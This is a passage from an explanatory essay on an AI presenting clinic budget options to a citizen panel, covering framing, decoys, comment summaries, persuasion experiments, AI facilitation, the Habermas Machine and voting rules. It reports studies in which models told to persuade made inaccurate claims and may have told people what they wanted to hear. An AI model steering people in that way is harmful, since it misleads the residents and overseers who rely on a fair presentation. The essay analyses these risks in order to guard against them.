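The percentage would be informative if the distribution came from evidence, such as a survey of the weights residents hold after discussion. Without such evidence, the AI should report the weights at which the best plan changes. It changes from South to Even when a northern unit counts for 3/4 of a southern one, and from Even to North when the two count equally. These thresholds are the same on every scale, and panel members can compare them with their own views.

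### Describing the same plan in different words

Describing the same options differently can change which one people choose. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain program. When other people read that 400 would die under the first program, only 22% chose it.

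The effect has held up reasonably well. According to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger found it reliable, though its size depends on task design. *CogBias* (2026) describes the effect as moderate. The Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with 36 groups of participants and found an effect about half as large as the original.

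Unlike the disease problem, the clinic's figures don't involve gambles, but the AI still has to choose a baseline. Under the North plan, the south gains 2 units compared with nothing, loses 3 compared with Old, and loses 4 compared with Even. All three descriptions are accurate, but "gains 2" sounds like a benefit and "loses 4" sounds like a cut. If Even is in force when the panel meets, the comparison with Even will seem natural, so the interim plan affects how the options are described as well as how people vote.

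The AI should describe every plan with the same sentence structure, giving both districts' gains first and then the changes from Old and from Even. It should also check whether its sources frame the districts differently, because it may repeat their framing. For example, a report on northern illness may describe deaths while a report on southern services describes patients treated. *CogBias* cites two studies from 2024 in which language models were about as susceptible to framing as people are, and some models trained to follow instructions were more so.

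### Whether Mixed could act as a decoy

Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding an option hardly anyone wants can lead more people to choose another. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) defines a decoy as an option that resembles another (the target) but is inferior to it. The decoy isn't clearly inferior to the target's competitor, so only the target is clearly better than another option. People then choose the target more often, though the decoy gives them no reason to.

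Later research has cast doubt on how widely this happens. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that the effect may be confined to options described entirely in numbers, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room. Other experiments have reversed the effect by changing the layout. A decoy is unlikely to matter much in a discussion among people who know both clinics, but it could matter when they first read the AI's table, which is all numbers.

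The AI shows Mixed beside the shortlist. Mixed gives the north 7.5 units and the south 4, while North gives them 10 and 2. If the table lists each district's gains, Mixed isn't a textbook decoy for North, because North is better for only one of the two districts.

A table of scores can turn Mixed into a decoy that makes North look better. If the AI prints scores at *w* = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, North beats Mixed in every column, while Even loses to Mixed in two of the three. Adding a column for 0.4 breaks this pattern, because Mixed scores 5.4 there and North scores 5.2. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.45 would make the pattern hold at every admissible weight. The AI should therefore list Mixed's gains instead of its scores, in a separate note that explains why Mixed is off the shortlist.

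Old is a more likely decoy. Only Even is better than Old for both districts, so showing Old makes Even stand out from North and South as the one option that clearly beats another. The panel has to know the present arrangement, so the AI can't leave Old out, but it can describe Old in a paragraph about current services instead of adding it as a fourth row in the table of choices.

### Summarizing what residents said

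If residents send in hundreds of comments, the AI will probably summarize them for the panel. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models do this, using 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to judge summaries by 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions.

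In the clinic case, southern residents make up only 40% of the population, so a combined summary could reduce their comments to a sentence about "some concerns" even if they all object to the same thing. The AI should summarize each district's comments separately, at equal length, and give the number of comments behind each point.

The order and tone of the comments matter too. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the overall sentiment of the source in about 22% of cases and overemphasized its opening in about 6%. They tested small models that are now well out of date, so these rates don't apply to current ones. But both errors are easy to look for. The authority can shuffle the comments, ask for a second summary and see whether the main points change.

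### How far AI can move opinions

The panel may also question the AI directly, and experiments suggest that AI has the most influence in conversation. In the largest experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The models were told to persuade, and they moved people's agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, remained.

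The models persuaded people mainly with factual claims. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. With every setting chosen for maximum persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

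Lin and colleagues published related experiments in *Nature* the same week, in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the American sample was 2,306 people, who knew the AI would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate the chatbot favored rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris, and Harris supporters just over 2 points toward Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where the samples were about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American.

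The chatbots in these election experiments had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But the ones arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Telling an AI to be truthful therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be equally accurate about both sides.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested AI against skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. AI also raised more money for a charity than professional canvassers did, so its influence isn't limited to survey answers.

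When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had made things up.

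These effects fade. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This does little to protect the clinic decision, because the panel will vote within days or weeks of talking to the AI.

### What carries over to an AI that informs

Researchers told the models in these experiments to change people's minds, but the clinic AI has no such instructions. The effect sizes therefore show how much someone could sway a panel by secretly telling the AI to favor one option, not how much it would sway the panel by default. Panel members also hear from each other and from experts, whereas most participants in the experiments heard only one speaker.

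The way the models persuaded people does carry over. They did it mainly by giving people a lot of information, which is also how an AI informs them. If northern hospitals keep better records than southern ones, an AI that answers every question as fully as it can will supply more facts about northern patients, and the panel may move toward North without anyone having argued for it.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied AI models in a role closer to the clinic's. Each of the 4,088 American participants talked with one of six models about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade, but about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

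The average changes on 65 proposals tended to go in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. Hewitt and his co-authors take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial, though they note that a different process can produce a similar result.

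In the deliberative polls, people's views moved closer together. After the AI conversations they were slightly further apart, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear. If that happened on a panel with members from two districts, private conversations would make northern members surer of North and southern members surer of South. The panel should therefore put its questions to the AI in a shared session, where everyone hears the same answer and can object to it.

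### Safeguards

The AI should publish the range with the evidence or argument behind each end, along with the thresholds at 3/7 and 1/2. Residents can then see that the South plan depends on the lowest part of the survey's interval. This takes little work and makes every later challenge easier, but few people will read it closely, so it can't be the only protection against steering.

**Letting people contest the bounds.** Residents will judge the bounds more fairly if they don't yet know which plan each bound favors. But many won't see why a bound of 0.40 rather than 0.44 matters until they have seen the plans. The council could take one round of challenges before it releases the scores and another afterwards. Someone other than the AI's operator should rule on the challenges in both rounds.

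**Letting people add plans** is the only safeguard here that could have added the mobile clinic to the options. It can also let in decoys. For example, a northern official could submit a plan with gains of 9 and 1, which is worse than North for both districts. The AI's test for dominated options removes such a plan, but it might not remove a near-copy of North with slightly different gains, so the council also needs a rule for merging nearly identical plans.

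A second AI could also present the options, but it may share the first one's slant. In *DeliberationBench*, the six models tested, each from a different company, moved people's views in very similar ways. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* offers voters a separate prompt for auditing the main AI's output, but its developers haven't yet tested the toolkit with real users. General-purpose models are also weak judges of this kind of work. In the study of public comments, their ratings of summaries always had a correlation below 0.4 with people's ratings.

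It would be better for each district to choose someone to present its own plan, and for a third person to present Even, the compromise, which would otherwise have no advocate. An AI can help all three prepare. They should have equal time, and the AI's answers should be about as long as theirs. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments felt they had learned less from the AI when it had to be brief, so its full answers should be available in writing to anyone who asks.

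Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model that was trying to change their views. The warning cut the change in their views by about half without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Also telling them which side the model would take didn't clearly reduce the change further. The study doesn't show whether people also discounted accurate information, which would hurt a panel that relies on the AI for its facts.

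Panel members can read the plans in different orders, so that each plan benefits equally from any advantage of coming first. Three plans have six possible orders, so in a panel of 24, four members can read each order. The same method works for baselines, with half the members reading changes from Old first and half reading changes from Even first. Varying the order can't correct for a missing plan or a biased range, because those are the same in every version.

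### How many people an audit needs

To learn whether a presentation steers people, the authority can randomly assign them to two versions and compare their choices. Suppose 50% choose North after reading one version and 65% after reading the other. The number of people needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 set the usual standards: a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With 0.50 and 0.65, *n* is about 170, so the test needs 340 people in total.

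A panel of 50 has only 25 people for each version, so the test would detect this shift less than one time in five. The second version would have to raise North's share to about 86% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The panel's members also talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent and the test is even weaker than these figures suggest. Finding no difference between the two versions is therefore almost no evidence that the AI didn't steer the panel.

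The authority should test the material on other residents before the panel meets, perhaps in an online survey. Even a test with 340 people won't detect small effects. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, which could decide a close vote, takes about 1,560 people per version. Councils that use the same AI could share the work of testing one template.

Testing a conversation is harder than testing a page, because each person asks different questions and gets different answers. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a version of a chatbot, but not the effect of what was said in the conversation. The authority could learn that one version of the AI wins more votes for North, and reject that version, but it would not know which answers caused the difference and so would not know what to repair.

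The authority can also swap the districts' names again and count the facts each answer offers in favor of each plan. If the balance follows the names and not the figures, the AI has a slant. This test needs no volunteers and can detect small differences in the text, but it can't measure how much they affect a reader.

### Whether a neutral presentation exists

A sceptic can object that presenting options without steering is impossible, because every table has a first row, every change needs a baseline, and somebody has to decide which facts to include. Hewitt and his co-authors concede as much about deliberative polls, where experts have to select the briefing materials without a "view from nowhere". The sceptic may add that if steering is unavoidable, the AI might as well steer people toward a good plan.

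The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Presentations differ in how much they influence people and in whether anyone can detect and correct the influence. Listing North first for everyone gives it an advantage that rotating the order would remove. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.5 without saying so takes away the choice. An AI that steers toward "a good plan" must judge which of the three is good, and the authority referred that judgment to people because the evidence didn't settle it.

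The AI should include any fact that could move someone across one of the thresholds, whichever plan the fact helps. The lists of facts for each plan can be fair without being the same length. If the north really is much sicker, leaving out some of the evidence to keep the lists equal would mislead the panel.

The authority can also test whether residents' choice depends on how the options are presented. Suppose that in the advance test 60% of residents choose North when the table shows changes from Old, but 45% do when it shows changes from Even. Neither figure shows what residents really think, so the authority should test again, showing everyone both baselines and varying their order. If most people choose the same plan whichever baseline comes first, the baseline isn't determining the result. If the majority still changes with the order, residents don't yet have a settled view for the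 panel to reflect, and its members will need time to form one through discussion.

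## Running the deliberation and reaching a decision

Suppose the council appoints seven panel members from each district and a chair from neither. All 15 can vote, so a vote between two plans can tie only if someone is absent or abstains. The panel's work has six steps.

| Step | What people do | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Members read the plans and thresholds, then privately record a first ranking | Answer questions in front of everyone |
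| Hear those affected | Patients and staff from both districts speak | Check factual claims |
| Discuss reasons | Members explain what would change their minds | Point out facts nobody has mentioned |
| Vote | Members rank the plans in secret | Count |
| Publish | The panel releases its counts, reasons and dissents | Draft text for members to correct |
| Appeal | A separate body hears complaints | Recalculate with corrected figures |

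The first ranking lets the council see later whether the discussion changed anything. The hearing should come before the argument because testimony can change the figures in the table. For example, a nurse might say that the Even plan would leave both clinics half-staffed. If so, Even's gains are lower than 6, and the AI should correct them before anyone votes.

### What discussion changes

Discussion rarely makes people agree, but it can help them see what they disagree about. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this idea by looking for single-peaked preferences in rankings from nine deliberative polls. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the farther they lie from it in either direction. On the line South–Even–North,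 for example, someone whose favorite is South must prefer Even to North, and nobody ranks Even last.

List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. Across 13 questions, that share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on questions that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. On three prominent questions, including the future of the British monarchy, it didn't rise on average. The gain was about 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and 5 points among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise.

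Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 questions. But in eight cases, discussion changed which option could beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. So a panel may well choose a different plan after discussion, even if its members are no closer to agreeing.

List and colleagues think people often come to place the options along the same line in three steps. They settle on what the choice is mainly about, order the options on that basis, and then find their own position. Participants in Texas could learn that coal was cheap but dirty, gas was cleaner but more expensive, and wind was cleaner and more expensive still. The clinic's moderator could ask members how much a northern unit should count against a southern one, which puts the three plans in order. The moderator shouldn't insist on this line, though, because a member may care about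 something else. And if the budget has been in the news for months, discussion may not bring members' rankings closer to a single line.

Discussion could also push people toward extremes. Sunstein (2000) described group polarization, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking to each other. Members become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging view, so the group hears a biased selection of the facts.

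Later evidence from organized deliberation is more reassuring. Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls in *Deliberative Distortions?* to see whether small groups became more uniform, moved toward the nearer extreme or moved toward the views of their more advantaged members. None of these happened routinely or strongly. Esterling, Fung and Lee used random assignment to discussion groups on US fiscal policy in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (2019), and their results also contradict the idea that small groups generally polarize. These events had balanced materials and mixed groups. A clinic panel that split into northern and southern groups would lose the protection of mixed groups, so every small group should include people from both districts.

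Averages can also hide important changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss this. The clinic panel should therefore ask members which arguments changed their rankings.

### Who does the talking

Even on a balanced panel, some members can dominate the discussion. In an experiment described in ScienceBlog's *Why women speak less when they're outnumbered*, women in most groups spoke for less than 75% as long as men. The gap disappeared when the researchers told groups to decide unanimously. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (2014) found that under majority rule, women in groups with few women received more hostile interruptions than supportive ones and then lost influence. Requiring unanimity or including more women helped.

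Requiring unanimity gives members a reason to listen to everyone, but it would let a single member keep the interim plan in force. A reasonable compromise is to look for a plan that everyone can accept and, if there is none by the deadline, decide by majority. Members may still listen less than they would under a unanimity rule, since they know that a majority will eventually be able to outvote the rest, so the moderator should give each person a turn before anyone speaks twice.

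AI facilitators haven't yet solved this problem. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task. Each person saw only some of the facts about three candidates, and each person's facts favored a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. In some groups, a language model that didn't know the right answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement.

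With this help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The success rate was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. In groups with a shared facilitator, members also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one of them had seen, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. But the facilitators didn't make members' shares of the words in the discussion more equal.

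Unlike the choice between North and Even, the hiring task had a correct answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer case, with two experiments in which 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, but most groups already agreed closely after talking, which left little room for improvement. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, though the number of turns each person took was about as unequal as before.

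The facilitators also affected how the money was split. The Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points lower with one type of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with another. Judging from the conversations, this may be because facilitators kept repeating the splits that participants had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal seem more reasonable. Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but the risk is easy to avoid. The clinic AI can remind the panel of a fact about northern waiting times that no one has mentioned, but it shouldn't keep repeating one member's suggestion that the north deserves double weight.

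The AI shouldn't sit on the panel as an ordinary member either. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), agents with no special role changed how strongly groups agreed, what they agreed on and whether people felt the result was theirs. The effects didn't grow steadily with the number of agents. A small proportion of agents sped up agreement without changing what groups agreed on, but a budget panel has no need to risk an AI member changing its decision.

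### The Habermas Machine and what followed

The best-known attempt to have AI find common ground predates these trials. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It mediates between people who never talk to each other directly. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The participants rank these and criticize the winner in private, and the system writes revised statements for them to rank.

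A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains why the system combines rankings. An earlier version used predicted strengths of agreement, which requires comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences and may reward people who exaggerate. The same problem of comparison left the clinic with a range of weights.

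The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a participant who was trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning, and they preferred the system's 56% of the time. In the main experiments, the majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points. In the first set of these, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge.

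People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers also ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

These results show that the system could write statements people liked, but *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that they can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or just accepted a well-chosen phrase. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that designing a discussion to produce consensus conflicts with Habermas's own theory. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and his co-authors had replied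 in 2024 that people can endorse a statement that fairly records their disagreement. That is a good answer to Volpe, but such a statement doesn't tell a panel which plan to adopt.

Successors have tried to improve the voting rule or reduce the work for participants. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that minorities influenced the 2024 statements only on average, and seeks a voting rule that would guarantee them influence each time. Because people have limited time to read and write, *Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative that proposes and ranks statements for them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, this process always produces a winner but can favor bland statements that nobody objects to.

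A bland statement would be particularly unhelpful for the clinic. All 15 members might endorse "both districts deserve good care", which is compatible with all three plans, North, Even and South. The moderator should ask whether a shared statement rules out any plan before treating it as progress. AI representatives would also remove the stage where members hear a patient and reconsider. Systems like these are more useful after the vote, when the panel needs an accurate account of its reasons and disagreements.

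### A vote of 15

Suppose the members now rank the plans as follows. The last column gives the weights that would produce each ranking.

| Members | First | Second | Third | North's weight, *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | South | Even | North | Below 3/7 |
| 2 | Even | South | North | 3/7 to 7/15 |
| 3 | Even | North | South | 7/15 to 1/2 |
| 7 | North | Even | South | Above 1/2 |

If only first choices count, North wins with 7 votes, against 5 for Even and 3 for South. But in head-to-head votes, Even beats North by 8 to 7 and South by 12 to 3. Without Even on the ballot, North would have beaten South by 10 to 5, and nobody would have known that a majority preferred Even to North.

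The Even plan wins because all 15 members' weights fall on a single line. With only two districts, one number, *w*, sets the whole weighting, and the scores of any two plans cross at most once as *w* changes. Members with weights above the crossing prefer one plan, and those below it prefer the other.

When the members are ordered by weight, the eighth has the median weight. Whichever of two plans this member prefers, either all seven members with lower weights or all seven with higher weights prefer it too, which makes a majority. The panel's majority ranking is therefore the median member's ranking: Even, North, South.

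This argument works for any number of plans, even if the rankings aren't single-peaked. If the panel restored Mixed, a member with *w* = 0.48 would rank the plans Even, North, Mixed, South. That ranking isn't single-peaked on the line South–Even–Mixed–North, because Mixed lies between Even and North but ranks below both. The members can still be ordered by weight, so the median member still decides.

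The panel should compare plans in pairs because other ways of counting rankings can miss the median winner. One common method repeatedly eliminates the plan with the fewest first choices. Here it eliminates South, whose three votes pass to Even, and Even wins. But if the two members who ranked Even first and South second had reversed them, Even would have had only three first choices and been eliminated. North would then have beaten South by 10 to 5, although Even would still have beaten North by 8 to 7 in a direct comparison.

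Members may also vote tactically. If only first choices count, South's three supporters can make Even win by voting for it. If the panel compares plans in pairs, North's seven supporters can all rank Even last, though they prefer it to South. South then beats Even by 10 to 5, while Even still beats North and North beats South. Some methods break such a circle by ignoring the narrowest result, which here is Even's win over North, so North would win.

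One way to prevent this is to have each member name a favorite, then count the votes along the line from South to North until the eighth, which is for Even. A North supporter who names another plan can only move the result away from North. This method is fair only if the members accept the line, because it assumes that nobody ranks Even last.

### How majorities can go in a circle

Some people may sincerely rank Even last, like the panel members in the earlier example who feared two half-staffed clinics. Suppose five of North's seven supporters share that fear and rank the plans North, South, Even. South now beats Even by 8 to 7, Even beats North by 8 to 7, and North beats South by 10 to 5. This is a majority cycle, so no plan beats both of the others. No line fits more than 10 of the 15 rankings, and with three plans and no ties, the best line can never fit a smaller share.

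The panel should settle whether the clinics would be half-staffed before it votes, since this is a factual question. If the fear is mistaken, the cycle may disappear. If it is correct, the AI should lower its estimate of Even's gains, which may also change other members' rankings.

A cycle can occur with three districts even if everyone agrees on the facts and ranks plans only by weighted gains. Suppose an eastern district joins and the authority has three new plans. Five members give the north a weight of 1/2 and the other two districts 1/4 each. Another five favor the south in the same way, and the last five favor the east.

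| Plan | Gains for north, south, east | Score for north's supporters | Score for south's supporters | Score for east's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1, 9, 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5, 1, 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Plan A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by 10 votes to 5. Fixing the weights now takes two numbers, so the members are spread over a triangle instead of a line, and there may be no median member. Discussion might still prevent a cycle by leading people to see the choice mainly as one between city and countryside, which would put the plans back on a line.

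If a cycle remains, the panel should report all three results to the council and say that it has no majority choice. The council can then choose a plan and explain why. If the panel instead held the votes one after another, their order would determine the winner, as in the earlier example.

### When the panel can't settle on a plan

An 8–7 vote is valid, but the council should look at who voted for each plan. If all seven northerners voted for North, all seven southerners voted for Even, and the chair broke the tie, the vote mostly reflects the districts' interests. The council then has good reason to look for a plan with broader support. If each plan had votes from both districts, the result is better evidence that members considered more than their own district.

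If a member is ill and the vote is 7–7, the panel could spend one more session on the reasons that divide it. The AI could also look for a plan between North and Even. A plan that gained 8 units for the north and 4 for the south would be nobody's favorite, but the south would get only 2 units less than under Even, rather than 4 less under North. If the panel is still tied at the deadline, the council should use the tie-breaker it adopted beforehand or make the choice itself.

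The ballot should also let members reject every plan and say why. If most of them want a plan that isn't on the list, such as a mobile clinic, the AI should score it and the panel should vote again. If they think the total budget is too small, they should tell the council, but they still have to choose a plan for the existing money.

Sometimes a majority rejects every plan but doesn't agree on an alternative. For example, five members may want more for the north and five others more for the south. The panel should then return to the pairwise votes, with Even in force in the meantime.

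A panel might choose Old, although Even is better for both districts. Its members may care about something missing from the table, such as an old ward where families have known the nurses for years. The AI should show the panel how Old compares with Even and ask for its reason, but shouldn't quietly replace its choice. If the reason is sound, the council should add it to the comparison and consider whether the ward could also stay open under Even. If nobody can give a reason, the council should refuse the recommendation and publicly explain why.

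If a panel chooses a plan that is worse than another only within the agreed range of weights, however, it may be disputing the range. Its members should then give evidence or arguments for a weight outside the range, and the council should have someone independent examine their case.

### Publishing the reasons and hearing appeals

The panel should publish the result of every pairwise vote, the reasons members gave and how many gave each reason. A report that said only "Even won" would omit that Even beat North by one vote and that three of the eight members who chose Even over North wanted South. The losing side should write its own account of why it disagreed. An AI can help with the drafting, but the members should approve the wording, because a fluent summary could make it seem that the majority shared a reason when it didn't.

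An appeal should succeed if it shows that an important fact was wrong, that the panel broke its rules or that the plan leaves patients below the guaranteed level of care. If a corrected survey showed that North was better on every moral view in the range, for example, the council would have to reopen the decision. A procedural fault matters more when the vote is close. If one member of the 8–7 majority turns out to own land beside a proposed clinic, the panel should vote again without that member.

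A southern patient who only repeats an argument the panel has already considered should get an answer but not a new vote. Otherwise, the losing side could keep appealing until the budget year ended.

### Whether a decision should narrow future weights

Suppose the council adopts Even. If it was choosing by weighted gains, it acted as if *w* were between 3/7 and 1/2. An AI could use that narrower range the following year.

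The narrower range would settle some choices that the original range left open. For example, two new plans with gains of (5, 6) and (8, 3) have scores of 6 − *w* and 3 + 5*w*, which are equal at *w* = 1/2. Within the original range from 0.4 to 0.7, neither plan is always better. Within the narrower range, (5, 6) is at least as good at every weight, so the authority could choose it without convening another panel.

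Consistency is the stronger reason to narrow the range. Suppose the council is offered (5, 6) or (7, 3) next year, ignores its earlier decision and chooses (7, 3), which is better only if *w* is above 0.6. Together with Even, this gives the districts 13 and 9 units over the two years. Each decision is defensible separately, but choosing North this year and (5, 6) next year would have given the districts 15 and 8, which is better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

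The narrower range would have prevented this, because (5, 6) beats (7, 3) at every weight in it. But it would also bind people who may not have been choosing by weight. Some members may have supported Even because it was already in force, and others because they like equal gains.

The second group's reason could lead to a different choice next time. Suppose the next plans give (6, 5) and (2, 10). At every weight between 3/7 and 1/2, (2, 10) scores higher, so an AI that used the narrower range would pick the much less equal plan and justify it by citing a decision people made because they wanted equality.

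The vote also supports the new range's lower limit much better than its upper limit. Even's 12–3 win over South is fairly strong evidence that most members wouldn't accept a weight below 3/7, if they were thinking about weights. Its 8–7 win over North is weak evidence for an upper limit of 1/2, since one changed vote would have reversed the result. The council could raise the bottom of the range to 3/7 and leave the top at 0.7, which would keep the choice between (5, 6) and (8, 3) open.

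Even members who did choose by weight may not want to bind next year's residents. The council should therefore ask the panel separately, after the vote, whether this decision should limit the weights the AI uses in future, and for how long. Members should see examples such as (6, 5) against (2, 10) before they answer. If they agree and the council publicly adopts the limit, the AI can apply it until an agreed date and show which options the original range would have left open.

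If they don't agree, the AI should keep the full range but remind next year's panel of the earlier decision. It can warn that choosing (7, 3) after Even leaves both years' results worse than an available alternative, and ask what has changed. The new panel may have a good reason, such as a rise in illness in the north. If it doesn't, it can still choose (7, 3), but it should say publicly that it is departing from last year's decision.
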